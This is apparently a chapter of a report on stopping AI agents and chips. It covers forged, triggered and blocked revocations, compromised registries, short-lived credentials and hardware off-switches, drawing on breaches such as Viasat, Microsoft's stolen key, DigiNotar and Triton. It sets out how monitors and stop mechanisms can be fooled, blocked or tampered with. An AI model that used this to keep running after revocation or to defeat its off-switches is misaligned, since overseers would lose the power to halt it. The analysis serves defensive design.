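A deadline gives an authority a reason to act before it has checked, and with an automatic trigger no person checks at all. OpenAI's new rule for its most severe alerts requires staff to pause unless they can quickly disprove the alert. This is sensible for OpenAI's own test runs, where a wrongful pause does little harm. If a model provider applied the same rule to agents that run its customers' businesses, anyone able to set off the alert could halt a customer's work.

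An attacker may find it easy to set off an alert. Many firms will want to suspend an agent when somebody tries to give it hostile instructions, but Atlas, the travel agent in the earlier example, has to read messages from strangers. A competitor could put suspicious text in a hotel quotation. If the monitor halted any agent that received such text, the competitor could stop Atlas even if Atlas ignored the instructions.

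A monitor's measured rate of false alarms is a poor guide to how often an attacker can cause a stop. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one booking in 10,000 and Atlas makes 100 bookings a day. In ordinary use, Atlas would be wrongly stopped about once every 100 days. But an attacker who discovers what sets off the alarm can cause a stop every day. After a few weeks, the firm might switch off the trigger, and Atlas might then keep running when it should be stopped.

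An attacker can also get agents stopped by provoking them into behaviour that justifies a stop. In *Agents of Chaos*, a non-owner told two agents, Ash and Flux, to reply to each other's messages, and their exchange went on for at least nine days. An authority that halted them for wasting resources would have been right about their behaviour, but an attacker could have started the exchange to get them halted. People can also misread such evidence. In an earlier episode, an owner saw what looked like an endless exchange between agents, panicked and took Flux down. A user had in fact been prompting the agents every few messages.

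Automation is much safer when the evidence cannot be faked. A commenter on Böck's post suggested that whoever finds a leaked private key should use it to sign the revocation request. The signature would prove that the key had leaked, and no fake key could produce it. Böck replied that ACME, a protocol for automated certificate management, already allowed this, though perhaps only one certificate authority supported it at the time.

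An authority could reasonably automate full revocation on proof of that kind. Unusual behaviour by an agent is much weaker evidence, so it should trigger a milder response, such as a spending limit of zero until a person has looked at the logs. An attacker could still disrupt the firm by triggering this response, but for hours at most if somebody is available to check.

### Viasat's modems

An attacker who controls the authority's systems can issue stops directly, without impersonating the authority or giving it false evidence. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, an attacker disabled tens of thousands of modems that connected homes and businesses to a satellite internet service. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Viasat's satellite broadband service* (2022) attributes the attack to Russian military intelligence and reports that it disrupted military communications.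 The attack also disrupted the remote control of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany.

The service belonged to Viasat, an American company. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) traces the break-in to a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device that lets staff connect to a private network from outside. The attacker moved from there to the part of the network that operators use to manage modems, then sent many modems what the company calls "legitimate, targeted management commands". These commands overwrote data the modems needed to get online.

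The commands were legitimate in that the modems were built to obey them. Digital signatures would have helped only if the attacker could not also reach the signing system. If a revocation authority keeps its signing key on the network it uses for everyday administration, an intruder in that network may be able to issue stops that pass every check.

Viasat detected malicious traffic from modems in Ukraine at about 03:02 UTC. While its staff were responding, other modems began to drop off the network. From about 04:15, large numbers went offline across much of Europe over some 45 minutes. The company's overview does not give a date for the original break-in, so the attacker may have had access long before Viasat detected the traffic.

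Viasat stabilised the network within several days, but getting customers back online took longer. A factory reset could restore the modems, and some received a remote update. For many other customers, a new modem was the quickest solution, and by 30 March the company had shipped nearly 30,000 to distributors. This was a milder version of the attack on electricity meters that Anderson and Fuloria had imagined twelve years earlier. A forged stop that also erased an agent's settings or stored credentials would be similarly hard to reverse remotely.

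### The stolen Microsoft key

A thief with an authority's signing key does not have to stay inside its network to use it. In 2011, intruders at the Dutch certificate company DigiNotar showed how much damage false certificates could do. In 2023, hackers stole a single key that Microsoft used to sign the tokens that let people into their accounts. They signed their own tokens with it and gained access to email accounts around the world. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) links the hackers to China.

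The review, by a board of US officials and private experts, found that the hackers had got into 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. It was still replacing keys of this type by hand, and in 2021 it stopped replacing them after a major outage linked to the manual process. It had no automatic alert for old keys still in use. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let tokens signed with it open business accounts too. Together, the key and the flaw gave access to "essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world".

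The State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered the intrusion when it noticed odd activity on 15 June, a month after the earliest known access. An alert rule that its staff had written picked up more the next day. The rule relied on logs that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. It had produced false alarms before, but the department investigated anyway. Microsoft did not realise until 26 June that the hackers were signing their own tokens. By the end of 27 June, it had invalidated the key and cleared the stored data that might have kept the forged tokens working.

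When the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its work in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. It had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider and the use of a quantum computer to break the encryption. Microsoft suspected that the theft was linked to the same group's 2021 intrusion into its corporate network, but had produced no specific evidence. If that suspicion is right, the hackers may have held the key for about two years before anyone noticed.

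The hackers used the key to read email, but a thief who stole a key that signs stop orders could stop agents. The same neglect could leave such a key exposed. Microsoft had left an old key in service partly because replacing keys had caused an outage. A revocation authority would also be tempted to put off replacing its key, since a botched replacement could leave it unable to stop agents or could halt them by accident.

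Requiring several keyholders to approve each stop order reduces the risk from a single stolen key, but only if the keys are on separate systems. Otherwise an attacker could steal them all in one intrusion.

### Salt Typhoon and the wiretap systems

US phone companies maintain lawful-intercept systems to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. These systems resemble a revocation authority in that they let a small number of authorised people act on other people's communications through a central point. In 2024 it emerged that hackers known as Salt Typhoon, whom US officials link to China, had got deep into American telecom networks.

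The FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, reported in a joint statement that November that the hackers had compromised several telecom companies and stolen customers' call records. The hackers had also intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information covered by court-ordered requests from US law enforcement.

This last finding is narrower than many accounts of the case suggest. Defense-Aerospace's *FBI Reveals Salt Typhoon's Multi-Year Campaign That Breached Telecom Carriers*, for example, describes the campaign as a breach of lawful-intercept systems. The joint statement establishes that the hackers copied information connected with surveillance requests, but not that they could start or stop a wiretap. SecureWorld (2024) notes that the hackers could still have used the copied requests to learn whom American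 counterintelligence was watching.

The full scale is uncertain. Officials declined to say how many companies or people were affected, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024). US investigators said the wider campaign reached more than 80 countries, according to Defense-Aerospace, and CISA (2025) describes long-term access to critical infrastructure "across sectors and continents".

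Officials have said more about how long the hackers stayed than about when they got in. SecureWorld reports access lasting "months or longer". US agencies had been investigating since late spring 2024, but The Record reported that in December officials said the hackers probably still had access. CISA's recommendations include patching flaws that attackers are known to exploit, keeping logs in one place and securing the devices at the edge of a network, which suggests that many of the weaknesses were ordinary.

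A revocation authority would hold similar information, including which agents it suspected and what evidence it had. An intruder who could read this would learn whose agents were about to be stopped and what evidence the authority found convincing. The intruder might therefore be able to deceive the authority without stealing its signing key.

The victims of a forged mass stop would notice it within minutes, but the break-in behind it could go unnoticed for months or years. An attacker could prepare during that time and choose the day of the stop, as the Viasat attackers probably did for their attack. The absence of forged stops so far is therefore weak evidence that nobody can issue one.

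### Break-ins by AI systems

Officials or researchers have linked all three of these intrusions to states, which can fund skilled teams and long preparation. AI may give other attackers some of that skill. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the hacking ability of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that require a complete attack, from planning to recovery from mistakes, the average success rate rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. On hard challenges involving real software and hardware, it rose from 17% to 39%, though neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

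The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that AI hacking ability advanced rapidly up to February 2026, but its tests may be easier than real attacks. AISI notes that its simulated networks lack active defenders and defensive tools, and that models face no penalty for setting off alerts.

The lack of defenders in AISI's simulated networks matters less than it might seem. Viasat had staff watching its network, but they did not stop the attacker from reaching the management system. Microsoft learned of its intrusion from a customer. A revocation authority with alert defenders and a well-isolated signing key would be a much harder target than the simulated networks, but one run like an ordinary company's IT department might not be. Revocation authorities should also expect more attackers, since criminal groups and business rivals may soon be able to carry out break-ins that once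 needed a government's resources.

### Weaknesses in the cryptography behind signatures

A signed stop order is trustworthy only if nobody can produce the signature without the private key. Each type of signature relies on a mathematical problem that is too hard to solve in practice. An attacker who found a practical way to solve that problem could forge stop orders without stealing the key, and the forged orders would pass every signature check.

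OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's new post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

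The statement does not name the affected algorithms or describe the methods, so readers cannot tell whether any signature used for revocation is affected. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. But a separate government statement on the same day said that recent AI advances posed no immediate and widespread threat to current cryptography, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

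Stop orders are in some ways less vulnerable than secrets. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports an NSA warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they can. A discovery made in ten years can therefore compromise a message sent today. A stop order has to be trustworthy only while it is in force, so a later discovery does no harm if the authority changes its signatures before an attack on them becomes practical.

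However, the change has to be complete. If a booking service accepts both old and new signatures during the transition, a forger can use the old type. A similar problem contributed to Microsoft's 2023 breach, when software that received a combined list of consumer and business keys did not distinguish between them.

Signature checks are hardest to replace in hardware. The NSA warned that the algorithms behind firmware signatures, which a device uses to check its built-in software, "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime", according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). The same applies to hardware roots of trust, the components on which a device's other security checks depend. An authority can replace the signature on a software agent's token in minutes. But if its stop mechanism is built into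 equipment that can check only one type of signature, and attackers become able to forge that type, it may have to replace the equipment or leave it open to forged stops.

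## Revocations that are blocked or never take effect

A blocked stop is a rightful stop that someone or something prevents, delays or silently drops. Suppose thieves copy Atlas's token and the firm's administrator revokes it. If the revocation never reaches a hotel's booking service, the thieves can keep booking there while the administrator's screen shows Atlas as revoked. The administrator has no reason to phone the hotel or freeze the company card. A blocked stop can therefore be worse than having no way to stop the agent, because people who know they cannot stop it will look for another remedy.

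An attacker or a broken network link can block a stop command, and the person who gave it may be unable to tell which has happened. Web engineers have the longest experience with this problem, having struggled for well over a decade to make the revocation of website certificates work.

### Why browsers ignored unanswered checks

When a website's private key leaks and its certificate authority revokes the certificate, the revocation protects visitors only if their browsers detect it. ImperialViolet (2011), the blog of the Google engineer Adam Langley, explains that a browser can do this by downloading the authority's list of revoked serial numbers or by using OCSP to run a live check on a single certificate.

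Certificate revocation lists are an inefficient way to check one site, because the browser has to download the whole list. They also grow fastest in an emergency. In April 2014, the Heartbleed bug exposed private keys across the web. As sites replaced their certificates, one certificate authority's list grew from about 22 kilobytes to nearly 5 megabytes.

OCSP replies are small, but ImperialViolet (2012) put the median successful check at about 300 milliseconds and the mean at nearly a second. Deciding what to do when no reply came was harder. A browser could refuse the certificate (hard-fail, or failing closed) or accept it (soft-fail, or failing open). According to ImperialViolet (2014), everyone chose soft-fail, partly to avoid single points of failure. With hard-fail, an outage at one certificate authority could have taken large parts of the web offline.

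But soft-fail makes the check useless against most of the attackers it is meant to stop. To use a stolen certificate, an attacker has to intercept the victim's traffic, and anyone who can do that can usually block the status check too. The browser then gets no reply and opens the fake page. Langley's 2012 post compares such checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". The checks can work against an attacker who is close to the website's server and far from the visitor, but that attacker can get new certificates from other authorities.

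### The DigiNotar break-in

In the summer of 2011, an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued more than 500 false certificates, including one that covered Google's sites. In July, DigiNotar discovered the break-in and revoked the false certificates it found, but it did not tell the public and it missed the Google one. Someone used that certificate to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran. DigiNotar revoked it in late August, after a Gmail user in Iran reported a browser warning.

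By then, revoking individual certificates could not solve the problem. The intruder had tampered with DigiNotar's logs, so nobody could be sure they had found every false certificate, and browsers would accept even a revoked certificate if an attacker blocked the revocation check. In the biggest breaches of this period, browser makers shipped new versions that no longer trusted the breached certificate authority at all, as Clausing explains in a post for the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks online attacks. This worked because an updated browser rejected the authority's certificates without needing an online check.

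Because narrower measures had failed, browser makers could only reject DigiNotar's certificates as a whole, which also harmed its honest customers. The Dutch government used the certificates for public websites and for automated exchanges between agencies, and had to replace them quickly. At the government's request, Microsoft delayed the update that blocked them in the Netherlands for about a week. This kept public services running but left Dutch users exposed to the false certificates for longer. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September.

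### From live checks to short lifetimes

The web has since largely given up on live checks. In 2023 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, made OCSP, the protocol for live checks, optional and revocation lists mandatory, according to heise online's *Schedule published*. Lists had become more practical because browser makers had found ways to compress them and distribute them themselves.

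Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason. Each check of a certificate's status showed the authority which site someone was visiting and their internet address, and a government could have compelled it to keep the records. (Investigators had used DigiNotar's log of such checks to estimate the number of victims in Iran.) The service also took considerable resources to run, handling about 340 billion requests a month at its peak in 2025. Google's certificate authority planned the same change but postponed it to 1 May 2026 for customers who needed more time, according to Google Trust Services' *October 2025* (2025).

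Certificate authorities are also shortening the lives of certificates. ISRG, the organisation behind Let's Encrypt, admits that revocation "doesn't work very well". Its six-day certificates do not include an address where a browser could check for a revocation. If a key leaks, the damage ends when the certificate expires. In January, McPherrin (2026) announced in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* that any Let's Encrypt customer could now get one of these certificates, which last 160 hours.

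Most sites have not moved to short-lived certificates. The vast majority of Let's Encrypt's certificates still last 90 days, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. Let's Encrypt will cut the maximum to 45 days by February 2028, ahead of an industry limit of 47 days that takes effect in March 2029.

Six days would be far too long for most agents' credentials, since a thief could empty Atlas's budget in minutes. But a longer-lived credential makes an outage at the issuer less disruptive. A website that renews its 160-hour certificate halfway through can keep running during an 80-hour outage at the certificate authority, whereas an agent whose credential lasts a few minutes stops within minutes of the authority going down.

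### How long should an agent's credential last?

Suppose every agent must renew its credential every 15 minutes and halts if it cannot. A revoked agent then runs for at most 15 more minutes, but an outage of the revocation authority halts every agent within 15 minutes. With 24-hour credentials, both limits become 24 hours.

| | 15-minute credentials | 24-hour credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Longest a revoked agent can run | 15 minutes | 24 hours |
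| Average, if revocation comes at a random moment | 7.5 minutes | 12 hours |
| Time for an outage to halt every agent | 15 minutes | 24 hours |
| Share of agents halted by a one-hour outage | 100% | About 4% |

The last row assumes that agents renew only when their credentials expire and that expiry times are spread evenly over the day.

A designer might try to get both fast revocation and tolerance of outages by treating a reply that a token is revoked differently from no reply. A hotel's booking service could check Atlas's token with the authority every 15 minutes, reject it if the authority replies that it is revoked, and accept it for up to 24 hours if there is no reply. An ordinary revocation would then take effect within 15 minutes, and an outage of several hours would not halt any agents.

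However, the booking service cannot tell an outage from an attack. A thief who can block the authority's replies to that service can keep using the stolen token for up to 24 hours. If the designer removes the grace period, an attacker who knocks the authority offline can halt every agent. An attacker who can study the design will pick whichever attack it allows.

The firm could set different credential lifetimes for different actions, such as 15 minutes for Atlas's payments and 24 hours for its flight searches. A blocked stop would then put little money at risk, and a short outage would interrupt bookings but not most searches. This does not help with agents whose every action is urgent or dangerous, such as one that controls hospital equipment.

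### When a confirmation comes too early

A firm that revokes a stolen token will want confirmation that the revocation has worked, rather than having to wait for the token to expire. South describes the Shared Signals Framework, a standard for passing security notices between systems, as a way to spread revocations almost immediately. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested how reliably confirmation of delivery in a system of this kind shows that a revocation has taken effect.

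Liu and colleagues set up 16 servers in Amazon's cloud. Eight were gateways, which check an agent's requests before passing them to a file store or a database. Two other servers received revocation notices, and each forwarded them to four of the gateways. They then blocked the link between one of these two servers and its gateways and left everything else working.

The cut-off receiver accepted the revocation notice, stored it and confirmed receipt, but its four gateways never got it. Of the 225 requests sent after the revocation, 112 went through, and each changed a file or a database. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and on a second set of servers. Once the team restored the link, the gateways refused all 225 requests.

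Liu and colleagues point out that the experiment does not measure how often revocations fail in practice, because the 112 requests were just the ones assigned to the four cut-off gateways. It does show that a revocation can appear fully successful to its sender while half the system does not act on it.

They also tested a working agent, revoking its access just after it first used a tool. When the revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 more requests, all of which failed. When the link was broken, it made 344 more requests, all of which went through, and 145 changes followed. The agent used GPT-4.1 mini, an old model by 2026, and completed only 4 of its 60 task runs, so these counts are a poor guide to what a capable agent would do.

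Confirmations from the receivers cannot show whether every gateway enforces a revocation. Two systems could have receivers that stored the same notice and sent the same confirmations, even if every gateway enforces the revocation in one system and a single gateway fails to in the other. Somebody who sees only the confirmations cannot tell the two systems apart.

Liu and colleagues therefore require a receipt from every gateway and a separate check that no forbidden change occurred during a set period. They compared this with simpler rules on eight test cases, and the revocation had fully worked in only one of them. Trusting the receivers' confirmations led to a false report of success in the other seven. Trusting the gateways' receipts did so in five, because a receipt does not rule out that a change has already happened or that evidence is missing. The full check made no errors, but its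 designers had written the test cases. It also covers only registered gateways, so a forgotten one could still let a revoked agent through.

### A compromised registry

In Liu and colleagues' work, only a link had failed, and the servers were not compromised. An attacker inside the authority, however, can forge the confirmation. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) studied this threat in SAGA, a published system for controlling how agents contact one another.

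SAGA depends on a central registry, which records who owns each agent and which other agents may contact it. If Atlas wants to contact a hotel's agent, the registry checks the hotel's policy and gives Atlas a one-time key. The two agents use the key to create an access token with an expiry date and a maximum number of requests. An owner can tell the registry to revoke an agent.

The registry consists of a controller, which handles requests and checks permissions, and a database. An attacker who has compromised either can discard a revocation and send the owner a false confirmation. The owner then believes the agent has been revoked, while the registry still treats it as valid. Laws and colleagues carried out 16 attacks of six types, including this one. Other attacks let forbidden agents make contact, cut off permitted ones, or stole users' private data.

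Keeping several copies of the registry does not stop an attacker from blocking a revocation if the copies are designed only to survive crashes. In such a system, one copy usually leads the others, and the attacker may control that copy. Replacing the compromised part with a clean copy restores the owner's control but cannot undo what the agent did in the meantime.

Laws and colleagues built three main defences:

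- **Agreement among copies.** Enough copies must agree on each operation to outvote a limited number of compromised ones. Tolerating one compromised database copy takes four copies, compared with three to tolerate one crash.
- **Monitoring.** A separate program compares the requests that reach the registry with the changes in its database. If a revocation arrives and no matching change appears within a short window, 100 milliseconds in the tests, the program raises an alarm.
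- **Auditing.** Users send test requests whose correct result they know. For example, an auditor registers an agent, revokes it and then tries to reach it. If the attempt succeeds, the registry is not working as it should.

| Setup | Throughput for the most common requests, compared with ordinary SAGA | Registry delay in a test across three continents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAGA | 100% | 0.32 seconds |
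| Agreement among copies | About 1% | 2.45 seconds |
| Monitoring | About 95% | Under 0.35 seconds |
| Auditing | About 85% | Under 0.35 seconds |

Requiring the registry's machines to agree adds a tolerable delay, since the language models in the same tests spent between 8 and 34 seconds computing their responses. The loss of throughput is much more serious, because a registry that could handle 10,000 requests a minute would handle about 100. Requiring agreement only for revocations would not be enough, because a compromised machine could record a revocation correctly and then ignore it when the revoked agent next asked to contact someone.

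Laws and colleagues instead propose splitting the registry into parts and requiring agreement only in the parts that hold the most sensitive agents. With one part in ten protected this way, the average delay was 0.63 seconds, about twice that of ordinary SAGA. The split also limits how many agents a single break-in can affect.

Monitoring detected every attack in the tests after a brief delay, and it appears to offer the best trade-off of the three approaches. But it needs a trustworthy record of the registry's traffic and database, which the cloud operator would normally supply. A firm that distrusts the operator therefore needs to use auditing instead.

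Auditing detects an attack sooner when the attacker corrupts a larger share of requests. If a compromised registry corrupts 30% of them and an auditor makes three useful checks every 15 seconds, each round has about a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of detecting the attack, so detection takes about 23 seconds on average. If the registry corrupts one request in a thousand, detection takes about 83 minutes on average.

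These figures assume that the attacker treats auditors like everyone else. A thief who wants to keep only Atlas alive can drop that one revocation and handle all others correctly, and auditors testing their own agents would never notice. The firm would do better to try reaching Atlas itself after revoking it.

Requiring copies to agree is the strongest defence, but it does not prevent a compromised copy from leaking private data, and it fails if the attacker controls more copies than the system can tolerate.

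### Work that is already under way

Even a revocation that reaches every gateway can leave queued work in place, such as Skyway's payment to the airline. Suppose Haven has also queued a room purchase with a hotel. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* explains that the purchase could still go through after the firm had cancelled the task, revoked Atlas's token and seen the program exit.

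Under MCP and A2A, two protocols that agents use to work with tools and with one another, cancellation is a request that the other system tries to carry out. The confirmation of a cancelled task is especially easy to misread because it does not prove that the work has stopped.

The paper's remedy has two main parts. The authority first makes a "cut", a permanent record that retires Atlas's authorisation and prevents anyone from issuing new permissions under it. Each service that can take a protected action, such as charging a card, then sets up its own "fence", after which it refuses any action that relies on the retired authorisation, including orders already in its queue.

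Suppose the authority revokes an agent's permission at 10:00:00 and the hotel starts enforcing the revocation at 10:00:04. If the hotel commits to the purchase at 10:00:02, the purchase stands and the hotel must issue a receipt. If the order comes up for payment at 10:00:05, the hotel refuses it. Some delay like this is unavoidable in a system spread across companies, but the firm at least learns exactly what happened during it.

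The authority must also account for work in transit. An airline might send an order to a hotel and then report that it has none left to send, while the hotel reports an empty queue because the order hasn't arrived yet. Both reports would be true, but the order would still be active. The protocol therefore gives every handover a unique number and requires a record of how each one ended.

The protocol lets Haven's separately authorised work for the sales team continue, but only after a new check confirms that the work no longer depends on Atlas. It then gives one of three verdicts: the old authorisation can cause no further protected actions, it still can, or there is not enough evidence to tell. The protocol never counts a missing reply as a success, however much time has passed. If a hotel's system offers neither a fence nor a reliable way to check on an order, the verdict may stay uncertain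 indefinitely.

In the tests, a program scheduled an action before the attempt to stop it. The action went through in both tests that used only cancellation, and in one that used a cut without a fence. With both a cut and a fence, the system blocked the action in all four tests, including one after a restart and one in which a program had opened the records before the cut. All 17 test cases, which also covered problems such as missing evidence, came out as expected. A separately written checker gave the same results for all 17 and rejected 44 records that had been altered to be false but internally consistent.

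These tests used dummy actions and no outside services. They are good evidence that the design works as intended, but not that it would work between real companies. A hotel would have to build the fence and keep the receipts, and it may not want to pay for that when the benefit goes mostly to firms whose agents have gone wrong.

If a service doesn't issue these receipts, the firm may not know whether a payment went through. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) warns that repeating a purchase after a request times out may buy the item twice. An administrator who revokes Atlas and then rebooks the hotel by hand could also pay for the booking twice.

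### Triton and the plant that shut itself down

An attacker can also disable a shutdown mechanism before anyone needs it. In 2017, hackers installed malware, later called Triton, on safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers are separate from the ones that run the plant, and they shut equipment down if conditions such as pressure or temperature become dangerous. An attacker who controlled them could have prevented an emergency shutdown, and the operators might not have discovered this until the emergency. The US government later linked the malware to a Russian state research institute.

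The intruders are not known to have got that far. The plant shut down in June 2017, but the investigation missed the intrusion. In August, some of the controllers detected an internal fault and shut down part of the plant, and investigators then found the malware. Nobody was hurt. Because the controllers were designed to fail closed, the attack's known effect was an unnecessary shutdown, which led to its discovery.

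A physical key switch on the controllers could have prevented the reprogramming, but somebody had left it in the position that allowed changes. Such neglect is hard to notice in equipment that acts only in emergencies, because a disabled safety controller looks much like a working one on an ordinary day. Testing an emergency shutdown at a chemical plant is expensive and can be dangerous. Testing revocation is much cheaper. An authority could revoke a harmless test agent every hour and check that the services themselves reject its credentials.

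## AI chips that need permission to run

A model provider can close an account and a booking service can refuse a token, but neither can stop someone who has stolen a model and runs it on their own computers. Some researchers therefore propose designing AI chips to work only while an authority keeps renewing their permission.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, sets out an early version of this idea. Each high-performance data-centre chip would contain a security module that stops the chip from running unless it has up-to-date software and, where the rules require one, a current licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. They thought export control was the most promising early use. The United States restricts sales of its best AI chips to China, but smugglers get round the rules. A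 smuggled chip would be worth much less if it needed regular licence renewals from an American authority.

### How the licence works

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives the most detailed account of the exchange between chip and authority:

1. When the chip powers on, its usage allowance is zero. A security circuit generates a long random number, which the chip's owner passes to the authority.
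2. The authority uses its private key to sign a licence for that number and sends the licence back.
3. The circuit checks the signature with a public key built into the chip. If the signature is genuine, the circuit adds to the allowance.
4. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the circuit stops doing its part of the chip's work.

The circuit generates a new number for each renewal, so the owner cannot reuse an old licence. The chip does not need an internet connection, because the owner can carry the numbers and licences on a storage device.

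The chip halts unless somebody renews its licence, rather than running until somebody stops it. Short-lived agent credentials work the same way, but an agent whose token expires loses only one permission, while the chip can no longer compute at all. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, argue that no other remote off-switch is reliable, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and can block any stop signal.

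*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a gentler scheme from the research organisation RAND, in which an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its normal performance. A model's reply that usually takes three seconds would then take about five minutes, so most agents that depended on the chip would in practice stop working.

A chip licence is a blunt way to stop an agent. If the authority withheld licences from the chips that run the model used by Atlas, the travel agent, every other customer's agents on those chips would halt too. Atlas's program could still send its requests to a model somewhere else. Petrie suggests that later versions could license particular models or tasks, but for now the proposal makes most sense as a last resort against somebody who controls the hardware and will not cooperate.

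### What the designs claim to resist

A chip's owner can attack a licence in ways that a user of a remote service cannot, such as opening the chip, measuring its power use to extract secrets, or disturbing its voltage as it checks a signature. CNAS acknowledged that commercial security modules are not built to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware. It proposed starting with firmware updates, then making chips show visible evidence of tampering, and only later trying to make tampering impossible.

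Petrie and colleagues propose putting each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second "guarantee processor" that monitors everything entering or leaving the chip. If someone breaks the seal, the device wipes its keys and can also permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses. The guarantee processor could enforce other rules as well as licences. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers ways to add such features to both existing equipment and new chips.

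For the embedded off-switch, Petrie proposes scattering thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each controlling a simple but essential function, such as addition or data routing. An attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the functions they control. Each circuit takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would add about 0.5% to the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100 AI chip.

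| Design | Where the stop is | Attacker it is meant to resist | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS security module | One module on each chip | Varies with the setting, up to openly hostile owners | Existing modules are weak against physical attack |
| Flexible guarantees | A second processor, sealed in with the chip | States | Single point of failure; unknown effect on speed |
| Embedded off-switches | Thousands of circuits across the chip | A secret project with $1 billion; ideally, states | Exposed circuits with little room for defences |

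Ansari judges both newer designs to have weaknesses, and doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough once engineers add protection against power measurement and voltage attacks. Well-funded groups can carry out these attacks with equipment on open sale. States can go further and edit individual circuits, but doing that to thousands of chips would be implausibly expensive. They would do better to insert a flaw during design or manufacture that is copied into every chip. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found no single technique that gives enough protection against this.

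Ansari suggests a standard less demanding than perfect security. Tampering should cost companies and criminal groups more than compliance, and tampering by a state should leave evidence that inspectors can find. This standard is reasonable for a treaty between states that allow inspections, but it is much less useful against a smuggler whose data centre nobody can find.

### What exists and what does not

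Nobody has built an AI chip with Petrie's off-switches or a complete sealed guarantee processor. Ansari classes hardware off-switches and remote disablement as "requires R&D", meaning they are plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari classes shared control, in which several parties must approve a large training run, as "speculative".

Some of the parts needed for such chips already exist. The H100 has keys fused in at the factory, checks that its firmware is genuine when it starts, and can prove its identity to another computer. Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence. Fist (2024) describes a November 2023 demonstration in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and Mithril Security, a start-up, used an Intel processor's security module to restrict unauthorised use of an AI model. But the H100's features are meant to protect customers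 who share a cloud, and do not defend the chip against a physical attack by its owner.

CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate security. Ansari cites a further four years for the new chips to become widespread. If the firms started now, the chips would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. AI tools might shorten the design work, but data centres would still have to replace the chips they already own, and a determined group could keep using old ones.

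### Stopping chips by doing nothing

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues warned that governing AI through chips could concentrate power, and recommended procedural safeguards. Petrie's paper leaves open who should authorise chips and on what grounds. It is mainly about stopping owners from using chips without permission, so its security analysis barely covers the risk of an authority wrongly withholding permission.

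One signing key could govern a very large number of chips. A thief who stole it could issue unlimited licences, and the authority would lose its power to stop those chips. The thief could not use the key to halt the chips directly, whereas a stolen key for revocation orders could be used to halt agents. An attacker who wanted to stop many chips at once would try to destroy the key or cut the authority off from the chips. Petrie notes that losing every copy of the key would permanently disable the chips. Backup copies reduce that risk but give thieves more opportunities to steal the key. Petrie also recommends using different keys for different batches of chips, which limits the damage from either kind of attack.

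Petrie would have licences last for days so that chips could keep running through network failures. As with agents' credentials, longer licences tolerate outages better but make stops slower. Chips also lose their remaining allowance whenever they lose power, so a data centre that suffered a power cut could not restart its chips until it had new licences, even if the old ones had days left. An attack on the authority during a large blackout could therefore do far more damage than the same attack on an ordinary day.

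An authority can misuse licensing by asking for another form or letting an application wait, without ever issuing an order. A deliberate refusal may look like a backlog to the owner, and the chips will have halted by the time the owner is sure which it is. A revocation order, by contrast, leaves a signed document that the owner can challenge. Petrie and colleagues point out that an issued licence generally proves its own existence, but that it is harder to verify that an authority has not issued one. A published deadline for each renewal would help, because the owner could treat a late answer as a refusal.

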